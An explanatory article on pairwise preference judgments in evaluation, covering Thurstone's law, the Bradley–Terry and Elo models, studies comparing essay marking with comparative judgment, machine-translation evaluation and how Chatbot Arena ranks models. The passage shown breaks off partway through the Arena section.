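# Relative preference judgments in AI evaluation where no absolute standard exists

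## What a comparison measures when there is no correct answer

In relative preference judgment, a judge compares two or more pieces of work and picks the best, without scoring any of them. A statistical formula then turns many such choices into a ranking. Researchers and companies use the method on AI systems that write, advise or design, because that kind of work seldom has a correct answer to check it against. Psychologists were already using comparisons in the 1920s to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting, and chess federations rate their players with closely related mathematics.

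A chatbot user wants a note asking the upstairs neighbour, who plays the drums until eleven most nights, to stop at nine. The user also wants to stay friends with the neighbour. One system writes two sentences, saying that the sound comes straight through the ceiling and asking if it could end by nine. Another system writes most of a page. It praises the neighbour's playing, explains how sound travels in old buildings, asks the neighbour to stop at nine and offers a phone number for bad nights.

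An evaluator can mark outputs for an arithmetic problem against a *reference answer*, an answer already known to be correct or good. Someone could write a reference note to the drummer too, but hundreds of other notes would also be good, and some that share hardly a word with it would be better. If the evaluator marked notes by their similarity to the reference, those better notes would get low marks.

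The evaluator could instead write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for scoring an output. It might give one point each for naming nine o'clock, staying polite, making no threats and fitting on one page. Both notes score four out of four. But someone who has lived below a drummer may see at once that the praise in the long note will come across as sarcasm, which the rubric doesn't cover. The evaluator can add a criterion for sarcasm, but the next pair of notes will differ in some other way that the rubric leaves out.

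An *absolute judgment*, such as a score, a grade or a verdict of "acceptable", rates one output against a standard. A *relative judgment* is a decision about which of two or more outputs is better, and it is called a *pairwise comparison* when there are exactly two. Most people could answer "Which of these would you rather send?" about the two notes, even if they could not list their reasons. An *AI judge*, a language model that compares or scores outputs in a person's place, could answer it too.

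The psychologist Louis Thurstone favored asking which of two handwriting specimens is better because judging a single specimen means putting its degree of excellence into words, and "people vary tremendously in their use of superlatives" (*The Measurement of Value*, a 1952 lecture). One reader may call "excellent" what another calls "fine", and a comparison avoids the need for such words. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (Haak and Schaer, 2025) describes a similar problem with slanted news writing. Expert labels are scarce, and annotators who score a text for bias lack a common baseline, so each has to compare it with imagined texts at every level of the scale. Annotators who compare two real texts don't need to imagine others.

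None of this makes the choice correct. *Reliability* is how consistently repeated judgments, or different judges, give the same result. *Validity* is whether the result reflects what the evaluator set out to measure. If every judge picks the long note because it looks like more work, the votes are perfectly reliable but are no evidence of which note will keep the peace. Thurstone illustrated the distinction with a man whose words and actions on a controversial issue are entirely consistent but both misrepresent what he feels. Agreement among votes is evidence of reliability, but validity needs other evidence, which is hard to get without a reference answer.

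### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Thurstone's account of comparison, published in 1927 as *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, starts from the observation that a person shown the same two specimens on different occasions does not always choose the same one. Thurstone concluded that the quality a judge perceives in a specimen fluctuates. The most common impression marks the specimen's *scale value*, its place on a line from worse to better, and the other impressions scatter around it in a bell curve. The more ambiguous the specimen, the wider the scatter.

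In each comparison, the judge has one impression of each specimen and picks whichever seems higher at that moment. Suppose the short note has a slightly higher scale value than the long one. The short note will win more often, but sometimes it will seem curt and the long note will win. This inconsistency makes it possible to measure how far apart the notes are. A note that wins 52% of the time must lie close to the other on the scale, and a note that wins 95% of the time must lie far above it. If judges never wavered, every comparison would come out 100 to 0, and the votes would show which note ranked higher but not by how much.

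In Thurstone's notation the law is

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the scale values, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the widths of the two scatters, and $x_{12}$ is the observed share of wins converted into standard deviations of a bell curve (0 for 50%, about 0.67 for 75%, about 1.28 for 90%). The correlation $r$ measures how much the two impressions move together. A judge in a generous mood may see both specimens as better than usual, which raises $r$, while a striking specimen may make its neighbour look drab, which lowers it.

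Nobody can estimate all of that for every pair, so Thurstone listed five cases with more and more simplifying assumptions. The simplest, Case V, assumes that all specimens have the same scatter and that $r$ is zero. With the common scatter as the unit, the law becomes $S_1 - S_2 = 1.41\,x_{12}$. A note that wins 75% of the time then lies about 0.95 units above the other, and one that wins 90% of the time lies about 1.8 units above.

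Thurstone warned against assuming equal scatters without a test, and *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another of his papers, shows why with an example. Three specimens, A, B and C, are in rising order of quality, and each has a scatter 1.5 times as wide as the one before. On the underlying scale, the step from B to C is also 1.5 times the step from A to B. Yet the two steps look equal from the votes alone, with B beating A in 71% of comparisons and C beating B in 71%, because people's impressions of C are vaguer.

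Thurstone openly called the scale "at best an artificial construct" and said that if it had any physical reality, nobody had any idea what it was like. He defined it as whatever spacing of the specimens gives the impressions a bell-shaped distribution, and left it to experiment whether one spacing would work for all of them. So a scale value summarizes how particular judges choose when asked a particular question, and it need not match any property that an observer could find in the note by itself.

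### The Bradley–Terry formula and the Elo scale

Modern AI leaderboards mostly use a close cousin of Case V. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked it out in the late 1920s for chess tournaments, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each item a positive number, its strength $\pi$, and sets the probability that item A beats item B at

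$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. The probability depends only on the difference between the logarithms of the two strengths, just as it depends on the difference between two scale values in Case V. The models differ only in the curve that links a difference to a probability, which is normal in Thurstone's model and logistic in Bradley and Terry's. Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted results are usually very similar.

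Evaluators normally use the formula to estimate strengths from votes, choosing the strengths that would make the observed votes most probable. This method is called maximum likelihood. The basic formula allows only two outcomes, so it covers *decisive votes*, those with a winner, and must be extended to handle ties.

Most leaderboards print the result on the *Elo scale*, which takes its name from Arpad Elo, who devised the chess ratings. An Elo rating $R$ is the logarithm of the strength in stretched units:

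$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a win rate of about 91%. There is nothing special about 400. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, states in its own regulations that the rating scale "is an arbitrary one". (FIDE's printed table gives 92% for a 400-point gap, which is what Thurstone's normal curve yields if each player's form has a scatter of 200 points. The two traditions really are that close.)

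"Elo" also refers to a way of updating ratings one contest at a time. In the version that Haak and Schaer used for texts, every text starts at 1500. After each comparison, the winner gains 32 points multiplied by its predicted probability of losing, and the loser gives up the same number. Two texts at 1500 move to 1516 and 1484. A text that beats a rival rated 200 points higher gains about 24 points, while the favourite would gain about 8 for winning. The final ratings depend somewhat on the order of the contests. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once avoids this problem, and in Haak and Schaer's simulations it recovered the true order better than running Elo updates in every set-up.

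### Why the zero point stays open

Suppose three systems write notes to neighbours, and their ratings are 1200 for A, 1100 for B and 1000 for C. A is 100 points above B, so the formula predicts that A wins 64% of their comparisons. B is also 100 points above C, so its predicted win rate against C is the same. A is 200 points above C, which raises its predicted win rate to 76%.

The 76% figure follows from the two 64% win rates because odds multiply in this model. A 64% win rate means odds of about 1.78 to 1. Multiplying 1.78 by 1.78 gives odds of about 3.16 to 1 that A beats C, which is a 76% win rate. An evaluator could therefore predict that rate without ever comparing A and C directly.

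Next, add 500 points to every rating.

| Comparison | Original ratings | Predicted wins | Ratings plus 500 | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1200 and 1100 | 64% | 1700 and 1600 | 64% |
| B against C | 1100 and 1000 | 64% | 1600 and 1500 | 64% |
| A against C | 1200 and 1000 | 76% | 1700 and 1500 | 76% |

No prediction moves. The proof takes one line. The ratings enter the formula only as a difference, and for any constant $c$,

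$$(R_B + c) - (R_A + c) = R_B - R_A$$

Every set of votes is therefore as probable under the raised ratings as under the original ones, so no number of votes can distinguish the two. Statisticians say that the model is identifiable only up to an additive constant. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, analysts fix this constant by convention, either by making the logarithms of the strengths sum to zero or by giving one chosen item the value zero. Thurstone wrote in 1927 that "the origin of the psychological scale is arbitrary" and used one specimen as the zero.

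Preference votes can be the same whether all the systems are bad or all are good. Suppose systems A, B and C all write insulting notes, and A's are the least insulting. Judges prefer A to B 64% of the time, B to C 64% of the time and A to C 76% of the time. Now suppose three other systems all write tactful notes, with A's slightly more graceful, and the percentages are the same. The ratings and ranking would also be the same, so a reader who sees only the leaderboard cannot tell whether the notes are insulting or tactful. A million more votes would measure the gaps between the systems more precisely, but the reader still could not tell.

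In the running Elo update, the losing text drops by exactly as many points as the winning text gains, so the average rating stays at 1500 as long as the set of texts stays the same. Ten dreadful texts therefore have the same average rating as ten superb ones.

Some leaderboards hold one model's rating fixed. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). LMArena, which runs the site, explains in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* that its scores are "invariant to shifts", and that it sets their level by holding one model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1114. Ratings stay comparable from month to month because a newer model's score records its distance from Mixtral. The figure 1114 is arbitrary, and LMArena could have picked 114 or 11,140 instead.

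An *anchor* in the fuller sense is an item of fixed or known quality that evaluators include in the comparisons so that they can read the other ratings against it. Mixtral is an anchor for the arithmetic, but it is an anchor for quality only to someone who knows how good its answers are. Evaluators can also use a human professional's work as an anchor. In either case, they have to learn how good the anchor is from something other than the votes.

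Thurstone thought a different question could find the zero for some kinds of value. He asked several hundred people to choose between possible birthday presents, and their choices gave each present a place on a scale with an arbitrary zero. He also asked whether they would rather have presents A and B together or C alone. Suppose A, B and C stand at 3, 4 and 9 on the arbitrary scale, and people are evenly split between the pair and C. If the true values are all higher by a constant $c$, then $(3 + c) + (4 + c) = 9 + c$, so $c$ is 2 and the true values are 5, 6 and 11. The constant no longer cancels, because it appears twice on one side and once on the other.

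The trick works because two presents are worth roughly the sum of their separate values, which Thurstone assumed would hold for a handful of different objects. It probably would not carry over to notes, essays or designs, since two mediocre notes to the drummer do not add up to one good one. For such work, an evaluator who wants to know whether anything on the list is good enough has to ask for an absolute judgment at some point.

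### One dimension and enough overlap

The zero point would be undetermined even if every assumption of the model held. The most serious problem with the assumptions themselves is that they place quality along a single line. In *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, Thurstone (1929) made it a postulate that any measurement describes only one attribute of an object. Counting a table's legs, for example, does not describe the rest of the table. A judge choosing between two notes may weigh warmth, clarity and length at once, but the single rating records only the overall result.

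Sometimes judges' combined preferences have no consistent order. Suppose three systems each write a note, one brief, one warm and one funny. A third of the judges rank them brief, warm, funny, from best to worst. Another third rank them warm, funny, brief, and the rest rank them funny, brief, warm. The judges then prefer brief to warm, warm to funny, and funny to brief, each by two to one. Each judge's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. The Bradley–Terry model has to give all three notes the same rating and predict a 50% split for each pair, although the actual split is 67 to 33.

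Fang and colleagues illustrate the general point with rock-paper-scissors, where no set of scores can reproduce the pattern of wins. They also count what the model leaves out. Fifty systems form 1,225 pairs, each of which could have its own win rate, but the model has to describe them all with 49 free parameters. Having so few parameters lets it rank systems from sparse votes but also prevents it from representing a cycle.

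A single rating can mislead even when preferences contain no cycle. Thurstone imagined two political candidates who are equally popular on average. Some voters love the first and others hate them, while hardly anyone feels strongly about the second. In a two-way race, they split the vote evenly. Thurstone then added a third candidate, as popular on average as the other two and as bland as the second. He calculated that the divisive candidate would get half the votes and the bland ones a quarter each, if voters' feelings about the three were uncorrelated. The usual extension of Bradley–Terry to three or more options would give each candidate a third. So when judges pick the best of several outputs, a note full of jokes may do far better than its pairwise record suggests, because the judges who love it all choose it while the rest split their votes among the cautious notes.

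Asking narrower questions is a partial remedy. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses 1,271 debate arguments on 20 topics, for which crowdworkers supplied 13,952 pairwise comparisons. The workers judged which argument was better in logic, rhetoric or dialectical quality (roughly, how well it advances the discussion), and each quality has its own Bradley–Terry ranking. An argument can then rank high in rhetoric and low in logic. But somebody still has to decide beforehand which qualities count, which was also the difficulty with the rubric.

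The model also requires enough overlapping comparisons to link all the items. If judges compare A only with B, and C only with D, no chain of votes joins the two pairs, and each pair has its own arbitrary zero point. An analyst could add 300 points to both C and D without changing the predicted result of any comparison anyone has made, so the votes can't establish whether C outranks A.

A chain of comparisons is necessary but not sufficient. If a system wins every comparison, any finite rating is too low, because a higher one would make its record more probable. The mathematician Lester Ford gave the exact condition in 1957, and Hamilton and colleagues quote it: however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Finite ratings therefore require some losses by the leading systems. When analysts cannot count on such losses, they keep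 the ratings finite by adding a term that pulls them slightly towards the middle.

When comparisons link all the items, surprisingly few can be enough to rank them. Haak and Schaer simulated 1,000 texts, each with a hidden true score, and judges who erred more often when two scores were close. Comparing every pair once would take 499,500 comparisons. With 12,000, the ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the true order, where 1 is a perfect match. The texts had true scores only because the simulation assigned them, so the result concerns the arithmetic of combining comparisons into a ranking. It doesn't show how well human judges compare real essays.

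## School essays and machine translation: comparing and scoring tested on the same work

Real essays and translations have no true scores, unlike Haak and Schaer's simulated texts. But exam boards and translation researchers have asked human judges to both compare and score the same work, and the results show when comparing is more reliable and when the two methods are equally reliable.

### From pairs of essays to a scale

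In education, pairwise comparison is called *comparative judgment*. Suppose an exam board wants to rank 500 history essays. It uploads them to a website and recruits about twenty teachers. The website shows each teacher two essays at a time, side by side, and the teacher reads both and clicks on the better one. There is usually no detailed mark scheme and no button for a tie. Each essay appears at least a dozen times, paired with different essays and shown to different teachers. A computer then fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the clicks and gives every essay a rating. Researchers can correlate these ratings with other measures or use them in statistical tests, as Ian Jones and Ben Davies explain in *Comparative judgement in education research*.

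Alastair Pollitt, the method's best-known advocate in Britain, gave a 2004 conference paper titled *Let's stop marking exams*. For *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (2012), Whitehouse and Pollitt had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 essays on physical geography. They reported a reliability of 0.97, on a scale where 1 would mean no random error.

The ratings correlated only moderately (0.63) with examiners' conventional marks for the essays. Holmes, Black and Morin, in *Rank ordering versus marking*, a report for England's exam regulator, Ofqual, point out that two examiners who mark the same essays often agree no better than that. So the judges may have rewarded different things from the examiners, or the marks may have been noisy.

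### Why the choice of pairs inflates the figure

The 0.97 is a *scale separation reliability* (SSR), the share of the variation in the ratings that random error does not account for:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

Here $SD$ is the standard deviation of the essays' ratings and $MSE$ is the average of their squared standard errors. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and a typical standard error of 1, the SSR is (4 − 1)/4, or 0.75.

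Whitehouse and Pollitt used *adaptive* pairing, in which software keeps updating the ratings and mostly pairs essays whose ratings are close. This reduces the number of comparisons between very good and very bad essays, whose results are predictable. But Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate the SSR substantially, producing values above 0.8 even from random data.

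Suppose, for example, that judges toss a coin for every pair. After a few rounds, some essays have won more often than others by luck. The software then pairs these lucky essays with each other. Half of them win again, and beating a highly rated essay raises their ratings further. The lucky essays seldom meet the unlucky ones, so few comparisons can bring the two groups' ratings back together. The ratings spread out, and the formula counts the spread as real differences in quality. If the standard deviation in the example grew from 2 to 3 while the standard error stayed at 1, the SSR would rise from 0.75 to 0.89.

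Bramley and Vitello then tried both kinds of pairing on the same 150 English essays, with about 14 judgments per essay each time. The SSR was 0.97 with adaptive pairs and 0.72 with random ones. But when Benton and Gallacher reanalysed the data in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, they found that the ratings from random pairs better predicted the pupils' results in other English assessments. If the higher SSR had reflected a real gain in reliability, the ratings from adaptive pairs should have predicted those results better.

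The same inflation shows up across many studies. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, collected the original judgments from 101 sessions, most of them in education, and recalculated each session's reliability. The 19 adaptive sessions had an average SSR of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for non-adaptive sessions with similar numbers of comparisons.

Kinnear and colleagues also calculated the *split-halves reliability*, which is easier to interpret than the SSR because it measures how closely two groups of judges agree. An analyst randomly divides the judges into two groups, fits a separate set of ratings to each group's choices and correlates the two sets. The median over all 101 sessions was 0.79, against 0.91 for the SSR. The split-halves figure is somewhat too low because each group has only half the data.

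A meta-analysis of 49 educational assessments by Verhavert and colleagues found that each essay needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a scale separation reliability (SSR) of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Kinnear and colleagues set out to check that result and recommend at least 20 comparisons per essay, which usually gave an SSR of 0.8 or more in their data. Each comparison involves two essays, so a board with 500 essays would need at least 5,000 comparisons to follow this recommendation.

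More comparisons don't always produce high reliability, though. Three of the sessions that Kinnear and colleagues collected had an SSR below 0.8 even though each item was compared more than 100 times. In these sessions, members of the public compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams and pizzas, and collecting more comparisons doesn't remove differences in taste.

Adaptive pairing is still being used and studied. *Adaptive Selection Algorithm and Standard Error Termination Rule in Comparative Judgement* (Gürel, Şahin and colleagues, 2025) examines rules that end the judging once the standard error falls to a set level, using simulations of up to 1,000 essays and a writing assessment with 50 students. In March 2026 researchers published a trial of adaptive comparison on long university law essays. In *What the latest ACJ research means for real‑world assessment* (2026), RM Compare calls the results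 encouraging but admits that they raise practical design questions. RM Compare has an interest in the results because it sells adaptive comparison software. Given Bramley's work, a high SSR from adaptive pairs is weak evidence unless something else supports it, such as a second group of judges who compare randomly chosen pairs.

### Whether people judge by comparison anyway

Advocates of comparison also have a psychological argument. Laming (2025), in *Relativity in Human Judgment*, argues that no judgment is absolute, because people always judge one thing against another. Much of the evidence comes from experiments with simple tones. In a 1952 experiment, listeners heard tones one at a time, about 25 seconds apart, and had to identify each by number. They made no mistakes with up to four different tones. With five or more, they made more and more errors, and however many tones were used,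 they did no better than if they could tell about five categories apart. Yet people who hear tones in pairs can distinguish about 2,000 steps over the same range of pitch.

Psychologists have found a limit of about five on nearly every scale of sensation tested. The known exceptions, colour and angle of slope, seem to contain natural reference points. Laming's explanation is that listeners have no fixed internal scale and judge each tone against the one before. When a tone repeats, listeners tend to repeat their answer, but when the next tone is very different, their answers vary much more. If examiners work the same way, an essay's mark will depend partly on the essay marked before it. Laming cautions that results with tones may not carry over to exam scripts.

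In *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005), Stewart, Brown and Chater turned a similar idea into a mathematical model. The model uses only the differences between the current tone and earlier ones, together with the feedback on the previous answer. It reproduces the limit on how much listeners can identify without any long-term memory for how loud or high a tone is. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* presents two experiments as evidence against this account.

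Even if Laming is right about tones, it doesn't follow that an examiner should compare essays in pairs. One of the older experiments in Laming's book points the other way. In the usual procedure for judging lifted weights, a person lifts a standard weight and then a second one, and says whether the second is heavier. In 1928 two psychologists left out the standard, so that people lifted just one weight each time, and the judgments were about as precise as before. People seem to have used their memory of earlier weights in place of the standard, and an examiner halfway through a pile of essays has a memory of earlier essays too.

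Essays also differ in more than one way. Laming notes that listeners can identify more than five tones when the tones vary in both pitch and loudness. A mark scheme that makes an examiner consider argument, evidence and style separately might therefore allow finer distinctions than the experiments suggest. *Comparative Judgement*, from the exam board AQA, reports that sceptics see little evidence that people are better at comparing than at judging in other ways, and that they say the claim usually rests on Thurstone and Laming alone.

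### The same 150 essays, marked and compared

Benton and Gallacher used 150 essays from a 2014 English exam for 16-year-olds, all diary entries or blog posts of about 500 words. In earlier studies, 17 examiners had each marked all 150, and 16 other examiners had compared them in random pairs. Nobody knew the true order of the essays, so Benton and Gallacher tested how well each set of scores predicted the same pupils' results in other English language and literature assessments. Less noisy scores should predict those results better.

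The comparisons predicted better than a single examiner's mark. But comparative judgment differs from ordinary marking in three ways at once: it collects many judgments of each essay, gives judges a simple question, and processes their answers with a statistical model. Benton and Gallacher wanted to know which of these explained the better predictions.

Benton and Gallacher first considered statistical differences between examiners. Some examiners are harsh and others generous, and some use the whole range of marks while others stay near the middle. A comparison removes these differences automatically, because a harsh examiner is harsh to both essays. An analyst can also remove them from marks by subtracting each examiner's average and dividing by the spread of that examiner's marks. When Benton and Gallacher made this adjustment, single marks did as well as the adaptive comparisons, and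 their gap to the random comparisons shrank by almost half.

Benton and Gallacher then took every pair that a judge had compared and looked up the marks that one of the 17 examiners had given the two essays. They counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner and picked at random if the marks were equal. They used a different examiner for each judge's pairs. This gave them a full set of imitation comparisons from examiners who had never seen the essays side by side. When fitted with the same model, the imitation comparisons predicted the other results about as well as the real ones. Benton and Gallacher concluded that there is "nothing magical about placing two essays next to each other".

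In the real comparisons, a judge took 3.5 minutes per pair, or 1.75 minutes per essay, while marking an essay took about 7 minutes by the examiners' own rough estimates. But a mark contains more information than a win. It records roughly how much better one essay is than another, and it can place the essay against all 149 others. The imitation comparisons discarded most of this information. When Benton and Gallacher used the marks in full, two examiners' raw marks predicted about as well as 13.4 comparisons per essay, and adjusting the marks for harshness made them predict better. Marking an essay twice took about 14 minutes and comparing it 13.4 times took over 20, so marking got the same result in less time.

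Holmes and colleagues found much the same with history. One team of examiners had marked 60 answers to each of three exam questions. Between 12 and 15 examiners per question, some of whom had also done the marking, compared the answers in pairs online and, as a separate task, ranked all 60. The average correlation between two examiners' orders was 0.52 for ranking and 0.53 for marking. Agreement with the principal examiner, who leads the marking, averaged 0.59 for ranking and 0.57 for marking, a difference that was not significant.

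The paired comparisons, at 23 to 27 per answer, had an SSR of about 0.88. That figure describes a rating that pools a dozen people's judgments, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.53 correlation between two examiners working alone. Pooling also makes marks more reliable. By the Spearman–Brown formula for averages, the combined marks of eight examiners who correlate at 0.53 would have a reliability of about 0.90. Arguments for comparative judgment often compare figures like 0.88 and 0.53, but the difference mostly reflects the benefit of asking more people.

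### How anchor scripts turn a ranking into grades

Even with a perfectly reliable ranking of 500 essays, the exam board would not know how many deserve an A. *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements* describes two main uses of comparison in exams: replacing marking, and keeping grades at the same standard from year to year. The board needs anchors for the second use.

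In the ranking task used by Holmes and colleagues, the principal examiner picked six or seven answers to each question as anchors, which were clear examples of quality levels from weak to strong. The examiners discussed these at a training day. They then placed each new answer between two anchors and compared it with its neighbours to settle its exact position. A good anchor is easy to judge and of similar quality in all respects. An answer with brilliant analysis and hardly any facts would make a poor anchor, because examiners would disagree about where it belonged.

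An anchor with a known grade can connect the ranking to a standard. For example, a board could include some of last year's scripts in the comparisons with this year's, including a few that only just earned an A. The model puts all the scripts on one scale, and the borderline A scripts get a rating of 1.2. If this year's scripts with that rating have marks of around 64, the board can set the A boundary at 64. Holmes and colleagues describe similar earlier research, in which judges ranked packs of ten psychology scripts. Some scripts appeared in more than one pack, which linked all the packs. The resulting ratings correlated with the original marks at 0.81 to 0.88.

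Last year's examiners, not the judges in such an exercise, decided what an A is. If those examiners were too generous, this year's boundary will be too generous as well. The judges also have to allow for any difference in difficulty between the two exam papers, since a good pupil's answers to a hard paper may look worse than an average pupil's answers to an easy one.

### Translation: ranking, scoring and marking errors

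Translation researchers have changed their minds about comparison more than once, as *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) recounts. WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, runs a contest between translation systems in which people judge the output. In 2006, raters scored each translation out of five for fluency and for how much of the meaning it kept. In 2007, the organizers switched to relative judgment, asking raters to rank five translations of the same sentence or phrase. They hoped this would improve agreement, both between raters and between one rater's repeated judgments.

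In 2016 WMT adopted *direct assessment*, in which a rater gives a translation a score from 0 to 100. One ranking of five translations yields ten pairwise results, but it doesn't show whether even the best of the five is good. Direct scores give each system an average that doesn't depend on which other systems it was compared with. This method requires more judgments, since the averages become reliable only with about 15 or more scores per translation.

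As the systems improved, raters began mistakenly scoring high-quality human translations below machine output. In 2021 WMT introduced a slower method, *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), in which an expert reads a translation in context, marks every error, and labels its type and severity. The score is the total of the penalties for those errors. When direct scoring had trouble with small differences, WMT chose better-qualified raters and gave them a more exact task instead of going back to ranking.

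Song and colleagues asked whether comparison could improve that task. They used news articles translated from Chinese to English and from English to German, and for each language pair chose five pairs of translations that an automatic metric rated as close in quality. Professional translators judged them in three ways. In ordinary MQM, they saw one translation at a time. In the side-by-side version, they saw two translations of the same text and marked the errors in both. In the third version, they saw two translations but marked no errors and only chose the better one, with "much better" and "about the same" among the options. The same three translators judged a given translation under all three methods.

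The table shows how much the translators agreed on which of two translations was better (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and how often the method produced a tie.

| Method | Agreement, Chinese–English | Agreement, English–German | Ties, Chinese–English | Ties, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation, errors marked | 0.22 | 0.23 | 7% | 7% |
| Two translations, errors marked | 0.25 | 0.36 | 17% | 12% |
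| Two translations, better one chosen | 0.24 | 0.24 | 19% | 16% |

Agreement was low throughout. Choosing the better translation barely raised it, and marking errors in two translations at once clearly raised it only for German. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the gains were not statistically significant for these expert judges.

Seeing two translations side by side had a much larger effect on consistency. When both contained the same error, translators who saw them separately marked it the same way in both only 27% of the time for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. When they saw them side by side, the figures rose to 68% and 79%. Inconsistent marking is unfair because one system loses points for an error that goes unpenalized in the other. The translators also found errors they had missed before, especially errors of accuracy. A dropped clause, for example, is easy to notice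 when the other translation has kept it.

Some of the improvement may have come from practice, however, because the translators did the ordinary MQM marking in 2023 and the side-by-side work in 2024. They also became more consistent across translations they never saw together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese–English and from 46% to 64% for English–German. Song and colleagues suggest that working side by side sharpened the translators' standards in general, but another year of experience could have had the same effect.

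All three methods ranked the systems in nearly the same order. They disagreed about one German pair, where the simple choice reversed the other two methods' result, but not by a significant margin. At the usual 5% level, the simple choice showed a significant difference for eight of the ten pairs of systems, while each of the error-marking methods did so for six. These results don't clearly support Song and colleagues, who think that simple choices miss subtle differences because translators so often call a tie. They also don't show that the simple choice was more accurate, because nobody knows how many of the differences were real.

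The translators judged GPT-4's German translations twice in the side-by-side error marking, each time next to a different set of translations, and the standardized scores were almost identical (−0.29 and −0.31). This suggests that comparing and scoring can work together. Apparently a translator can use a second translation to spot errors and still give the first one a score that does not depend on which translation it was paired with.

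### When comparing helps, and what it costs

Comparison has the clearest advantage when judges share no scale and nobody can correct for the differences between them. Benton and Gallacher could adjust the marks for harshness because each examiner had marked all 150 essays. If someone judges only two pieces of work, an analyst has too few marks to estimate that person's harshness but can still use their preference between the two. Ratings of people raise a similar problem. *Is It All Relative?* reviews research on job performance, attitudes and personality, and concludes that rating people against one another generally gives more valid measurements than rating them one by one.

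There is also some evidence that comparing helps when the work is close in quality. Gill and Bramley (2008), in *How accurate are examiners' judgments of script quality?*, gave experienced examiners pairs of history or physics scripts with the marks removed. Most of the scripts were near the boundary between an A and a B. The examiners graded each script and also said which of the two was better. Their choices agreed with the original marks more often than their grades agreed with the original grades, and they were more confident in the choices. But an examiner guessing at random would get half the comparisons right and, if choosing among A, B and C, only about a third of the grades, so part of the difference in agreement arises because comparisons are easier to get right by chance.

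The choices also often disagreed with the original marks. When two history scripts were two marks apart, examiners picked the one with the higher mark 44% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss. The figure was 75% at four marks, 60% at twelve and 86% at sixteen. There were only 25 comparisons at each of the larger gaps, so some of this unevenness may be chance, and some of the original marks may have been wrong. Comparing may be the better way to judge close work, but it takes many comparisons to get a reliable result.

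When a quality is hard to break into criteria, comparison can produce a usable scale where scoring would be difficult even to set up. Kinnear and colleagues give the example of a study that asked 142 Brazilian legislators which of two ministries their party would rather have in a coalition government. It is hard to imagine a mark scheme for that. However, people do not necessarily agree more when they judge a piece of work as a whole. Song and colleagues' translators agreed least about the overall choice on longer passages and most on the shortest ones, possibly because the shortest ones had less to weigh up.

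Whether comparison saves time depends on the method it replaces. At 3.5 minutes each, the 5,000 comparisons for 500 essays would take about 290 hours. Two examiners could mark all 500 in about 117 hours between them, and based on Benton and Gallacher's results, the examiners' adjusted marks would probably be about as good as ratings from 13 comparisons per essay. AQA considers comparison impractical for marking exams on a large scale. In translation, comparison does save time, because marking errors is so slow. Song and colleagues estimate that asking experts only which translation is better costs about a third less than having them mark the errors in each.

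## Chatbot Arena: how votes become a ranking

Comparison suits Chatbot Arena because its judges share no scale and most of them vote too rarely for an analyst to correct for how harshly each one grades. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes on the site, an average of fewer than three each, on questions they had written themselves. *Chatbot Arena*, the founders' paper, similarly explains that the site asks visitors to compare answers because it would be hard to hold so many different people to one grading rubric.

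The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It became a company, LMArena, in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By June 2026 Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) gives just over 10 million comparisons, so the two counts may cover different things. The site is free to use, but Arena sells detailed analyses of how models perform with its users to AI developers, including companies whose models it ranks, and to other firms. By June 2026 these sales were running at $100 million a year.

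### From a prompt to the leaderboard

Suppose the person who lives below the drummer asks Arena for a note. The site has no preset questions, so the visitor types a request. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor can vote for either answer, click "tie" or "both are bad", or continue the conversation until one model does better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* states that only blind votes count towards the ranking, so votes don't count when visitors choose two named models to compare. In 2024 the founders also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker, because an answer that names its author isn't anonymous.

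The site shows some pairs of models more often than others. The founders designed a rule that favours the pairs whose next vote should reduce uncertainty most. In their simulation, random pairing needed 54% more votes than the rule did to estimate the win rates between models to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate the ratings. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* explains that Arena also shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

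A computer then fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together by maximum likelihood. The founders' version gives each vote a weight and looks for the ratings $\xi$ that make this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_t \frac{1}{P_t}\left[-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\xi_{\text{loser}}-\xi_{\text{winner}}}}\right]$$

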